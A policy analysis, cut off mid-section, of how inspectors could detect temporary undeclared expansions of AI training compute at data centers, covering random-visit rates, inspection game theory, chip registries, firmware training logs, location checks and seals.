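Inspectors have about a 48% chance of detecting the 60-day expansion with 4 visits a year, and about an 86% chance with 12. For a 90% chance of detecting it in the first 50 days, while there is still time to stop the training, they need about 17 visits a year. If governments then need a week to get the cluster switched off, inspectors need about 20 visits a year.

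The number of visits needed depends heavily on how fast the owner works. At the pace of xAI's expansion of Colossus, the same run would take 109 days, and about 8 visits a year would be enough. A run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 19 days at the faster pace, would require 44 visits a year.

Random visits are worse than evenly spaced ones at catching a change of known length. Seven random visits a year catch the 60-day expansion only 68% of the time. But they catch a 30-day change 44% of the time, and seven visits on known dates would never catch it. Interrupting a run to avoid a random visit doesn't help the owner, because the chance of detection depends on how many days in total the undeclared hardware is on site.

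### Why the rate should be constant

Owners can still partly predict inspections that fall on random dates. Suppose inspectors visit once in each calendar month, on a randomly chosen day. An owner visited on 2 March knows they will not return before 1 April, which leaves 29 days with no chance of a visit. If inspectors were instead equally likely to visit on any day, averaging 12 visits a year, the chance of a visit would be 3.3% every day, including the day after the last one.

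The gaps between visits then follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) shows how software can produce such a schedule. In its example, five inspectors share the work of inspecting each unit once every five days on average. The software rejects any plan in which the gaps at a unit differ significantly from an exponential distribution, so the unit can't use the number of past inspections to predict the next one.

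*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds a similar rule for regulators who inspect firms. Regular reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants to know a firm's quality, while random visits at a constant rate are best when it mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort. Inspectors who suspect a temporary expansion are closer to the second case.

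*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) is a field study that compared ways of enforcing a restriction on sales of hake, a fish. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often where inspectors came frequently on a predictable schedule as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. In markets with predictable visits, freezing the fish, another way around the rules, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second half. The frequent visits had given vendors more chances to learn the pattern. A government with an intelligence service would presumably learn an inspection schedule faster than the vendors did.

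### Owners who respond to the schedule

Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector and an operator each choose the best strategy against the other. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces them to Melvin Dresher, who published what was probably the first one in 1962 and suggested using it for a nuclear test ban. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The operator can count the visits, and the inspector catches a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens.

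The smallest case has two periods and one visit. Say the owner gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. The inspector visits in the first period with probability p.

- If the owner violates at once, the expected payoff is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.
- If the owner waits and the visit comes in the first period, the owner can violate safely in the second and gain 1. If no visit has come, it must come in the second period, so the owner complies. The expected payoff is p.

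The inspector does best by setting p = 1/3, which makes the two payoffs equal. The owner then expects to gain 1/3 either way. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game for any number of periods and visits, and for owners who violate more than once. If the inspector can commit in advance to the random schedule, the owner complies for as long as any visits remain.

A fixed annual quota leaves the owner free to commit violations after the year's last visit. If inspectors used up their 14 visits by October, an owner could complete the 60-day expansion before the new year. Random visits at a constant rate avoid this because another visit is always possible. However, the workload would be uneven, since a site averaging 14 visits a year would get more than 20 in about one year out of twenty.

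Much of the theory concerns violations that continue until they are detected. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) models an operator who watches each visit and then decides whether to begin a violation, while the inspector tries to detect it quickly. If inspectors make k visits in a period T and never miss a violation, the expected time to detection is T/(k + 1), as Avenhaus and Krieger show for a related game. Five visits a year would give about 61 days.

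In the continuous-time version of that game, the best inspection dates are evenly spaced. Even spacing suits an inspector who expects the extra chips to stay, but not one looking for a temporary expansion. Avenhaus and Krieger use a separate class of game for violations that inspectors must detect within a critical time, and a temporary expansion is that kind of violation.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that the expected time to detection with one perfect visit a year depends on what the operator can observe. If the operator can see the visit happen, it should come at mid-year, and the expected time is 183 days. If the operator cannot see the visit, or must choose in advance when to start a violation, the inspector should pick the date at random, and the expected time falls to 134 days.

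Games can also give the visit rate needed for deterrence. Suppose the owner gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if caught. In a simple model without false alarms, Avenhaus finds that the owner complies if the chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d). For random visits, that means

visits a year > 365 × ln(1 + d/b) / W.

When the gain and the loss are equal, just over 4 visits a year deter the 60-day expansion. When the gain is nine times the loss, it takes 14 visits, the same number as for a 90% chance of detection. Nobody knows the real ratio. A government that expected a decisive advantage from the model might put it far above nine. At a ratio of 99, it would take 28 visits.

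### Missed changes and false alarms

The calculations so far assume that inspectors detect the change whenever they visit during the window. If they have only a probability q of noticing it on each visit, the rate of visits that would detect it falls to qλ, so λ has to rise by a factor of 1/q to keep the same chance of detection. With q = 0.5, a 90% chance of catching the 60-day expansion requires 28 visits a year instead of 14.

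The same correction appears in models of lasting violations. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) considers two visits a year to a nuclear facility. If each visit misses a violation half the time and false alarms are negligible, the expected time to detection is half a year, the same as with one perfect visit a year.

Counting chips is unlikely to be the weak point. If 1% of the chips in a hall are undeclared, inspectors who check the serial numbers of 230 randomly chosen chips have a 90% chance of finding at least one undeclared chip. In the 60-day example, undeclared chips may outnumber declared ones ten to one.

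Getting access to the chips is a bigger difficulty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that inspectors also check rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and watch the exits so that nobody can move hardware out of a room before they get there. These measures matter because the formula assumes that each visit has an independent chance of success. If inspectors are never allowed into a particular room, they will miss the chips inside no matter how many times they visit.

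Inspectors can also raise false alarms. In their 2011 paper, Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore these when choosing inspection dates, because the trouble of clearing one up is small compared with what is at stake in a violation. That may be too optimistic for rival governments. With 2,800 visits a year and a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would wrongly accuse someone 28 times a year, and each accusation could become a diplomatic incident.

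### Advance notice

A visit is useless if the owner can undo the change between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. In the 60-day example, crews could remove 70,000 chips in a week, so a visit announced a week ahead can catch the change only if more than 70,000 chips are on site at the announcement. This condition holds from about day 15 to day 53, which shortens the useful window to 38 days.

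| Notice | Days on which an announcement would lead to detection | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None or two hours | 60 | 14 |
| 24 hours | 57 | 15 |
| One week | 38 | 22 |
| Ten days or more | 0 | No number is enough |

Inspectors who gave a week's notice would never catch the smaller expansion of 20,000 chips. The visit would still force the owner to stop the run while crews moved the hardware out and back in.

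An owner who changed only the software, by switching declared chips from serving users to training, could save the model, return the chips to their declared work within minutes and resume training after the inspectors left, losing almost no time. Even an unannounced visit might fail, because inspectors could take longer than that to get from the gate to the hall. For this kind of change, q is close to zero unless inspectors can examine records of what the chips did earlier.

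### Inspectors for 200 sites

An inspectorate has to divide its visits among all the declared sites. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker cites estimates from 2023 or earlier of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and expects that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. Baker compares these numbers with the IAEA's 2,900 field inspections a year and concludes that the workloads could be similar.

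That conclusion depends heavily on the number of data centers. If inspectors made 2,900 visits a year to 100 data centers, each would get 29, enough to catch the 60-day expansion 99% of the time. With 1,000 data centers, each would get about three, and the chance of catching the expansion would fall to 38%.

The estimate below assumes an agreement that covers 200 sites, each of which gets an average of 14 random visits and one full inventory a year. It assumes that four inspectors make each random visit, spending two days on site and three on travel and reports, and that each inventory takes up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. The inventory figure is the IAEA's for a large nuclear facility, which Baker also cites.

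| Task | Number a year | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random visits | 2,800 | 56,000 |
| Full inventories | 200 | 14,000–28,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 70,000–84,000 |

At 200 working days each, this takes 350 to 420 inspectors, not counting managers and laboratory staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

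Recruitment may be harder than one would expect from the numbers, because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The annual wage bill would be $28 million to $55 million at inspectors' pay, or $175 million to $210 million if everyone earned $500,000. Even the higher bill is less than a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100s. Many of the staff would only need to identify hardware, so they may not need to be paid as much as senior engineers.

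Inspectors could save time by concentrating on the sites where cheating is most attractive, as Avenhaus recommends based on earlier work on arms control. If only 50 of the 200 sites had the spare power and space for a large expansion, inspectors could make 14 visits a year to each of those and four to each of the others. This would cut the total from 2,800 random visits a year to 1,300. Inspectors would have to review the list of 50 sites whenever an owner added power or cooling.

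Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five people, who could otherwise make a total of 50 visits a year. If a temporary change lasts less than about 17 days, random visits with a 90% chance of detecting it would take more staff than a permanent post.

An advantage of sharing inspectors among sites is that an owner who knows the total number of visits still does not know how many will come to its own site, as Avenhaus and Krieger point out. A government, however, can count all the visits on its territory and see when inspectors enter the country. If the government is behind the violation, it has a safe period whenever a small team is busy elsewhere, much as it would after a quota of visits had run out.

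### What AI proposals recommend

Published AI proposals cover how inspections should be done in some detail but include almost nothing on how often they should happen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends that visits often be at short notice and at random times, with inspectors checking random samples of chips, but it gives no visit rate.

Wasil and colleagues give no number either, but they call New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, a suggestive precedent. It provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. If inspectors made 18 random visits a year to a single data center, they would have a 95% chance of catching the 60-day expansion. If those visits were spread evenly over 100 data centers, the chance of catching it at any particular one would be 3%. The treaty's inspectors could manage with far fewer visits per site because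 they were counting missiles and bombers that a state could not easily build and remove within two months.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centers, designed to protect trade secrets and limited to the largest clusters. That limit would keep the number of sites small, but the paper's pages on inspection don't give a frequency for visits. Existing regulation offers no model for setting one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check.

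The proposal that Andersson Sundén and colleagues published at Uppsala University in June 2026 would start with a monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. Inspectors would also make routine visits to top-tier sites, but the proposal does not specify how often.

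Triggers of this kind could reduce the number of random visits needed. If the network had a 60% chance of prompting an inspection during the 60-day window, about eight random visits a year would raise the overall chance of an inspection in that window to 90%, compared with 14 without the network. No one has measured how often such a network would detect a real expansion, so this reduction is hypothetical.

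These omissions are understandable, because the number of visits needed each year depends on the length of the window, and the proposals do not specify how quickly an owner could make the change that inspections are meant to catch.

### The 1963 dispute over inspection quotas

Even with an agreed window, governments would have to decide what chance of detection is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could provide reassurance, but they also created opportunities for spying. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*.

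Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection.

Three random visits a year to one data center would catch the 60-day expansion 39% of the time, and seven would catch it 68% of the time. Mathematics cannot determine whether 68% is good enough. The assumed length of the change is even more open to dispute. An opponent of an agreement could assume a 14-day change and demand 60 visits a year, while a supporter could assume a 90-day change and accept nine. According to Daley, opponents in the test-ban debate made similar use of the possibility that a state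 could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could choose the ones most favourable to a cheat.

Inspected states and companies have reasons to keep the number of visits low. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Frequent visits would also interrupt work. Baker assumes that an average nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. To keep the loss to two days at a data center with 14 visits a year, each visit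 could stop work for no more than about three and a half hours.

Daley warns that these pressures can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand further access. In the detection formula, the restrictions lower q, so the rival has to ask for more visits a year (a higher λ) to keep the same chance of detection. If restrictions reduced q to 0.25, a 90% chance of catching the 60-day expansion would take 56 visits a year, more than one a week.

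## Tracing accelerators after they have left the building

Inspectors could track the hardware instead of visiting more often. The method depends on whether the extra accelerators come from another declared site or from undeclared stock.

### Loans between declared sites

In nuclear accountancy, borrowing is a way to hide a shortage. Suppose sites A and B each declare 10,000 accelerators, but the owner has secretly moved all of B's to a third building. Inspectors count the accelerators at A on 1 March and at B on 8 March. Between the two inspections, crews truck A's accelerators to B, so the inspectors count the same 10,000 twice and think they have seen 20,000. Simultaneous inspections, which the IAEA uses, would prevent this, because inspectors at B on 1 March would find no accelerators there.

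Simultaneous counts help less against a temporary expansion, because the owner borrows accelerators to use them, not to have them counted. Suppose A declares 10,000 accelerators and B declares 20,000, and B lends all its accelerators to A between March and August.

| Date | Accelerators at A | Accelerators at B | Result of counting both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 10,000 | 20,000 | Both match their declarations |
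| 1 June | 30,000 | 0 | Neither matches |
| 1 September | 10,000 | 20,000 | Both match again |

If the owner knows that inspectors will count the chips at both sites, A and B, on 1 March and 1 September, it can lend chips from one site to the other between those dates without being noticed. Visiting A in March and September and B in June and December would cut the longest loan that avoids every visit from about six months to about three. But staggered visits bring back the risk of counting the same chips twice, so inspectors would also have to record serial numbers and check whether any appear on both sites' lists.

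Inspectors can also detect a loan of chips at the lending site, not just at the borrowing one. If visit dates are unpredictable, seven visits a year to each of the two sites give the same 90% chance of catching a 60-day loan as 14 visits to one of them. If ten sites each lend 10,000 chips to an eleventh, a visit to any of the 11 would reveal the loan, so each site needs only about 1.3 visits a year. At that rate, inspectors could cover 200 declared sites with about 255 visits a year, rather than the 2,800 needed if they could catch the expansion only at the site that grew. They would still need 2,800 visits if the extra chips came from undeclared stock.

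### A registry of chips

To check serial numbers, inspectors need a trustworthy list of them. Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each data-center AI chip. An international group of governments would start the directory at the factories. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Monitors would record each plant's output and follow the unfinished chips through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. The directory would link each finished chip's permanent identifier to its owner, who would have to report resales and broken chips. A large unexplained loss would lead to an investigation.

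Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. To catch temporary changes, the registry would have to name the building that holds the chips, and companies would have to report moves in advance. A registry of owners alone would not show that a company had moved 20,000 chips between two of its own buildings, because the owner would stay the same.

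With such a registry, inspectors could check a sample instead of doing full counts. Suppose a company has a million registered accelerators and has lent 100,000 of them to one site. If inspectors pick 22 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips the same day, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing from its registered building. The sample serves the same purpose as counting every site the company owns at the same time. Inspectors would need to be within reach of all those sites, or the chips would need a reliable way to prove their location remotely.

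### Logs that travel with the chip

A registry says nothing about what a chip has been doing. Shavit's 2023 proposal adds a log that stays with the chip when it moves. It has five steps:

1. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random times, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a copy of those weights to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact weights could produce. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that the owner cannot alter or sends it to a trusted server.
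2. For every training run, the owner keeps a record of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the model from different stages of training.
3. The owner reports the hashes from its chips, together with fingerprints of the training records that explain them.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry and examine them, wherever they now are. They confirm the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want inspectors in a data center can send the chips to a neutral site.
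5. The owner must match each hash to a training record. Inspectors test the record by repeating short stretches of the training and checking that they end close to the next saved copy of the model. They then check whether the run broke the rules.

The copies must be made at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would test the records on a computer cluster that both sides trust and has no outside connection. They would see the result of the test but not the data or the model. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

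### How many chips to examine

Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to examine in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run |
| H | Size of run above which the rules apply, in FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day |
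| T | Length of the training run, in days |
| C | Chips in the stock from which inspectors draw the sample |
| f | Average number of hashes a chip logs each day |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days |

An owner needs at least H/(a × T) chips to finish the run in T days. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one hash during the period. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that examining one chip exposes the run, and the rest of the formula gives the number of chips inspectors must examine to reach p. If the run lasts for several periods, inspectors can spread the examinations across them.

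The paper's main results assume chips as fast as an H100, 30-day periods, an average of one hash every ten days, and a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3 and PaLM are language models from 2020 and 2022. The last two rows are projections.

| Run to catch | Size (FLOP) | Chips examined a year, stock of 100,000 | Chips examined a year, stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
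| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Model with 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | Not given | 58 |

For a given training run, inspectors must examine about the same share of the chips regardless of the size of the stock. That share is about 24% a year for a run like GPT-3 and 0.06% for the trillion-parameter model, which takes far more chips to train.

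Shavit also estimates the staff needed to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 a year, the job would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

The world's stock has since grown to about 20 million chips. The table below is a new calculation that applies Shavit's formula to that total, keeping the H100's speed and the paper's other assumptions.

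| Threshold H (FLOP) | Chips examined a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.5 million | about 1,500 |
| 10^25 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10^26 | 15,300 | 16 |
| 10^27 | 1,500 | 2 |

For a threshold of 10^26, an owner would need about 38,600 chips for 30 days, or 0.19% of the stock. About 95% of those chips would log a hash, so each chip inspectors examine has a 0.18% chance of exposing the run, and they would need to examine 1,255 chips every 30 days. This is a cautious estimate, based on the owner's chips running at full speed. At the 40% utilisation of the 60-day example, the same run needs 2.5 times as many chip-days, and examining about 6,100 chips a year would be enough.

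The total of 20 million measures computing power, not the number of physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the same Epoch AI estimate in H100-equivalents, in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The sample size barely changes, because the formula depends on the computing power of the whole stock, a × C. But inspectors would have to choose faster chips more often. Otherwise, an owner could lower the odds of detection by training only on the fastest ones.

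These sample sizes also depend on Shavit's condition that the run reach at least twice the threshold, because a hash from before the crossing does not show that the run exceeded it. Examining 15,300 chips a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP or more. To have the same chance of catching the run in the 60-day example, which stops at 10^26 FLOP, they would have to set the threshold H at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and examine about 30,600 chips a year.

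Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers an owner's chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run that takes 100 times as long, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. Several owners could each contribute a few chips, as they might in an expansion that borrows from many companies. Shavit would address this by sampling the whole world's chips as a single stock, as in the calculation above.

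### Finding a run after the hardware has gone

Inspectors could use logs to find a run even after the exposure window has closed, if the chips are in the registry and the logs survive.

In the 60-day example, the owner uses 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world's stock, and about 94% of the owner's chips hold at least one hash by the end of training. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the run crosses it after seven hours, so almost every hash is evidence of a violation. Inspectors who then examine about 490 random chips from the worldwide stock have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. That chance is the same on day 300 as on day 61, and a second sample of the same size raises the overall chance to 99%.

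A shorter run leaves less evidence. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same 100,000 chips lasts three days, and only a quarter of the chips log a hash in that time. Inspectors would need to examine about 1,800 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run. Examining chips is still a large improvement over visits, which would have to be very frequent to catch a change that the owner can complete in 19 days.

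The interval between samples mostly determines how late inspectors discover the training run. If another government needs evidence within several months to restart its own programme, quarterly sampling might be enough. Detecting the run in time to stop it is harder because the chips hold few hashes early in training. For a 90% chance of an alarm by day 43, a week before training ends, inspectors would have to examine about 35 random chips every day, or 12,800 a year, and check the results immediately.

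Logs could also help at the expanded site. In the earlier example of a data center inspected in March and September, 10,000 declared chips and 20,000 undeclared ones are in the building during a 96-day training run. If the declared chips took part, nearly all of them would hold a hash from the run. An inspector who arrived on 1 September, after the undeclared chips had left, could discover the run by reading the log of almost any remaining chip. The logs would also show a switch from serving users to training, which counting the chips would not reveal.

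### Weaknesses of chip logs

No chipmaker is known to ship firmware that keeps these logs, though NVIDIA set a partial precedent when it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and that many lacked the necessary security features. Manufacturers might not be able to add the features later, and governments might not be able to find the chips. The stock is much larger now, and each year without the firmware adds more chips that would need another form of monitoring.

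Owners could also tamper with the logs. According to the paper, a determined owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections, so inspectors would examine the chips in person instead of trusting remote reports. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, and tamper-evident packaging could make the damage easier to spot. Inspectors would find it harder to rule out a hidden weakness that a state had worked with the chipmaker to put in the firmware.

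Some chips would probably be exempt from logging, because data-center accelerators also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, the logs can show only that the monitored chips did not take part in a forbidden run. Exempting even 5% of the world's stock would leave a million chips unlogged, ten times as many as the 60-day example requires.

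Checking the training records is another unsolved problem. An owner might invent a false record that produces the same hash, and researchers have already found ways to fool earlier versions of the test. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. Owners must submit their records before they know which tests the inspectors will use, which gives inspectors an advantage.

Finally, inspectors can sample only the chips in the registry, so they would not know to look for logs from a temporary expansion that used unregistered accelerators.

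### Chips that nobody has declared

Estimates of undeclared stock start from sales and production records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has not linked about 4.5 million of the world's AI chips to a particular company. Owners in China hold 1.12 million of these, and the other 3.36 million belong to a group that includes small known companies and unidentified owners. Further tracing might reduce the total to roughly a million.

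The owner of a chip may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can find a working data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data center above 10 MW in satellite images but missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

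These methods detect chips that are running. Undeclared accelerators waiting for a temporary expansion could sit in an ordinary warehouse, using no power and giving off no heat. They would use power and give off heat only at the declared data center, where outsiders expect to see both. To find them in storage, investigators would have to rely more on customs and sales records, informants and intelligence.

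Smuggling shows how much hardware can escape US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The Chinese government might know where many of these chips are, but an agreement would still depend on whether it declared them.

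For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimated that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most are in data centers too large to hide, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

The post applies the percentage first to all existing chips and later to China's chips alone, and the estimate is less reassuring on the first reading. ChinaTalk puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If 1.5% of that were missing, it would come to 42,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 300,000 if 1.5% of the world's stock were missing and all of it were in China.

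| Possible undeclared stock | H100-equivalents | Training time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's computing power | 42,000 | 69 days |
| 1.5% of the world's | 300,000 | 10 days |
| Median estimate of chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Chips without a traceable owner | about 1 million | 3 days |

The training times use the speed and utilisation of the 60-day example and leave out installation and removal. They also assume a site with enough power, about 300 MW for the second row and 1,000 MW for the last. Even the smallest stock could complete the run between two half-yearly inspections.

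Supporters of Plan A calculate that a secret programme with 1.5% of the world's computing power would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they plan to finish the most important work before then. But an agreement that bans individual runs aims to prevent every one of them, and 300,000 chips running all year could in principle complete 38 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The 98.5% figure also depends on unusually favourable politics. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and the project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

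If governments registered every new chip at the factory, the stock of undeclared chips would stop growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Old undeclared chips would become a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, but they could still become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

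### Chip location checks in late 2026

The most active work on tracing chips concerns smuggling, not training limits. In a ping-based check, a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than about 100 km away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

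Congress is considering whether to require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill. It would accept on-site inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

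On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would, on its own initiative, monitor more closely where customers deploy its chips. Some cloud providers outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for US government audits, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports. According to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026), the software runs on more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small fraction of the world's stock.

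The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It recommends a central system that checks chips' locations by pinging them, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. CSET considers the cost feasible and expects the system to make smuggling more expensive, but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers.

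Such a system would resemble the registry that inspectors need for temporary changes, and frequent pings could replace simultaneous counts. If every registered chip had to confirm its location once a day, inspectors would detect a 60-day loan between distant sites almost immediately. A loan between two data centers in the same city would be harder to detect, because their signal delays may differ by only a small fraction of a millisecond. A chip in storage could not reply, so inspectors would have to search in person for chips that had gone too long without replying.

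The Chip Security Act would also need changes before it could support an agreement on training. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill's security requirement covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so accelerators that stay in the United States would be exempt. The bill allows "periodic" on-site audits, but Rehman argues that they need to be random or at very short notice.

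The same version would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Negotiators expect to release the final text in December 2026. If that text keeps the March deadlines, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require basic security mechanisms, and stronger ones could take about four years.

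## Continuous monitoring between visits

Chip logs and location checks work only for registered chips. Instruments that stay at a declared data center could record any hardware that enters it, registered or not.

Continuous monitoring maintains continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has changed since the last check. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 accelerators on 1 March and leave instruments that record every delivery and departure. If the record is complete and shows no movement by the next inspection on 1 September, the inspectors can confirm that the site never held more than 10,000 accelerators between the two visits. They could not confirm this from the two counts alone.

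The value of each instrument depends on how the owner changes the site.

| Tool | Extra chips brought in | Declared chips swapped for faster ones | Declared chips switched from serving users to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on empty halls | Yes | No | No |
| Cameras | Yes | Probably | Only if crews rewire the racks |
| Monitored gates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power meters | Yes | Not if total power stays the same | Perhaps |
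| Network taps | Partly | Partly | Yes, once developed |
| Resident inspectors | Yes | Probably | Only with other tools |

### Seals on racks and empty halls

Opening a sealed door or cabinet breaks the seal or leaves signs of tampering. Inspectors could seal an empty hall, the switches that supply its power and any unused network ports. If the owner adds chips and removes them before the next inspection, a broken seal can still reveal the expansion. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to a description that Scher and colleagues quote.

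A broken seal does not show what happened afterwards, and a simple seal does not record when it broke. The owner might blame the break on a water leak or a fire alarm. Inspectors would not learn of the break until their next visit, unless the seal could send a signal.

Seals are less practical on working racks, which technicians have to open for repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses figures from Meta to estimate that hardware fails unexpectedly once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. Even if only some of them required opening a rack, inspectors would constantly be replacing seals.

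Seals would be better suited to a rule in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors or instruments must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. A seal on the power switch could provide that confirmation, with a meter as a second check.

### Cameras

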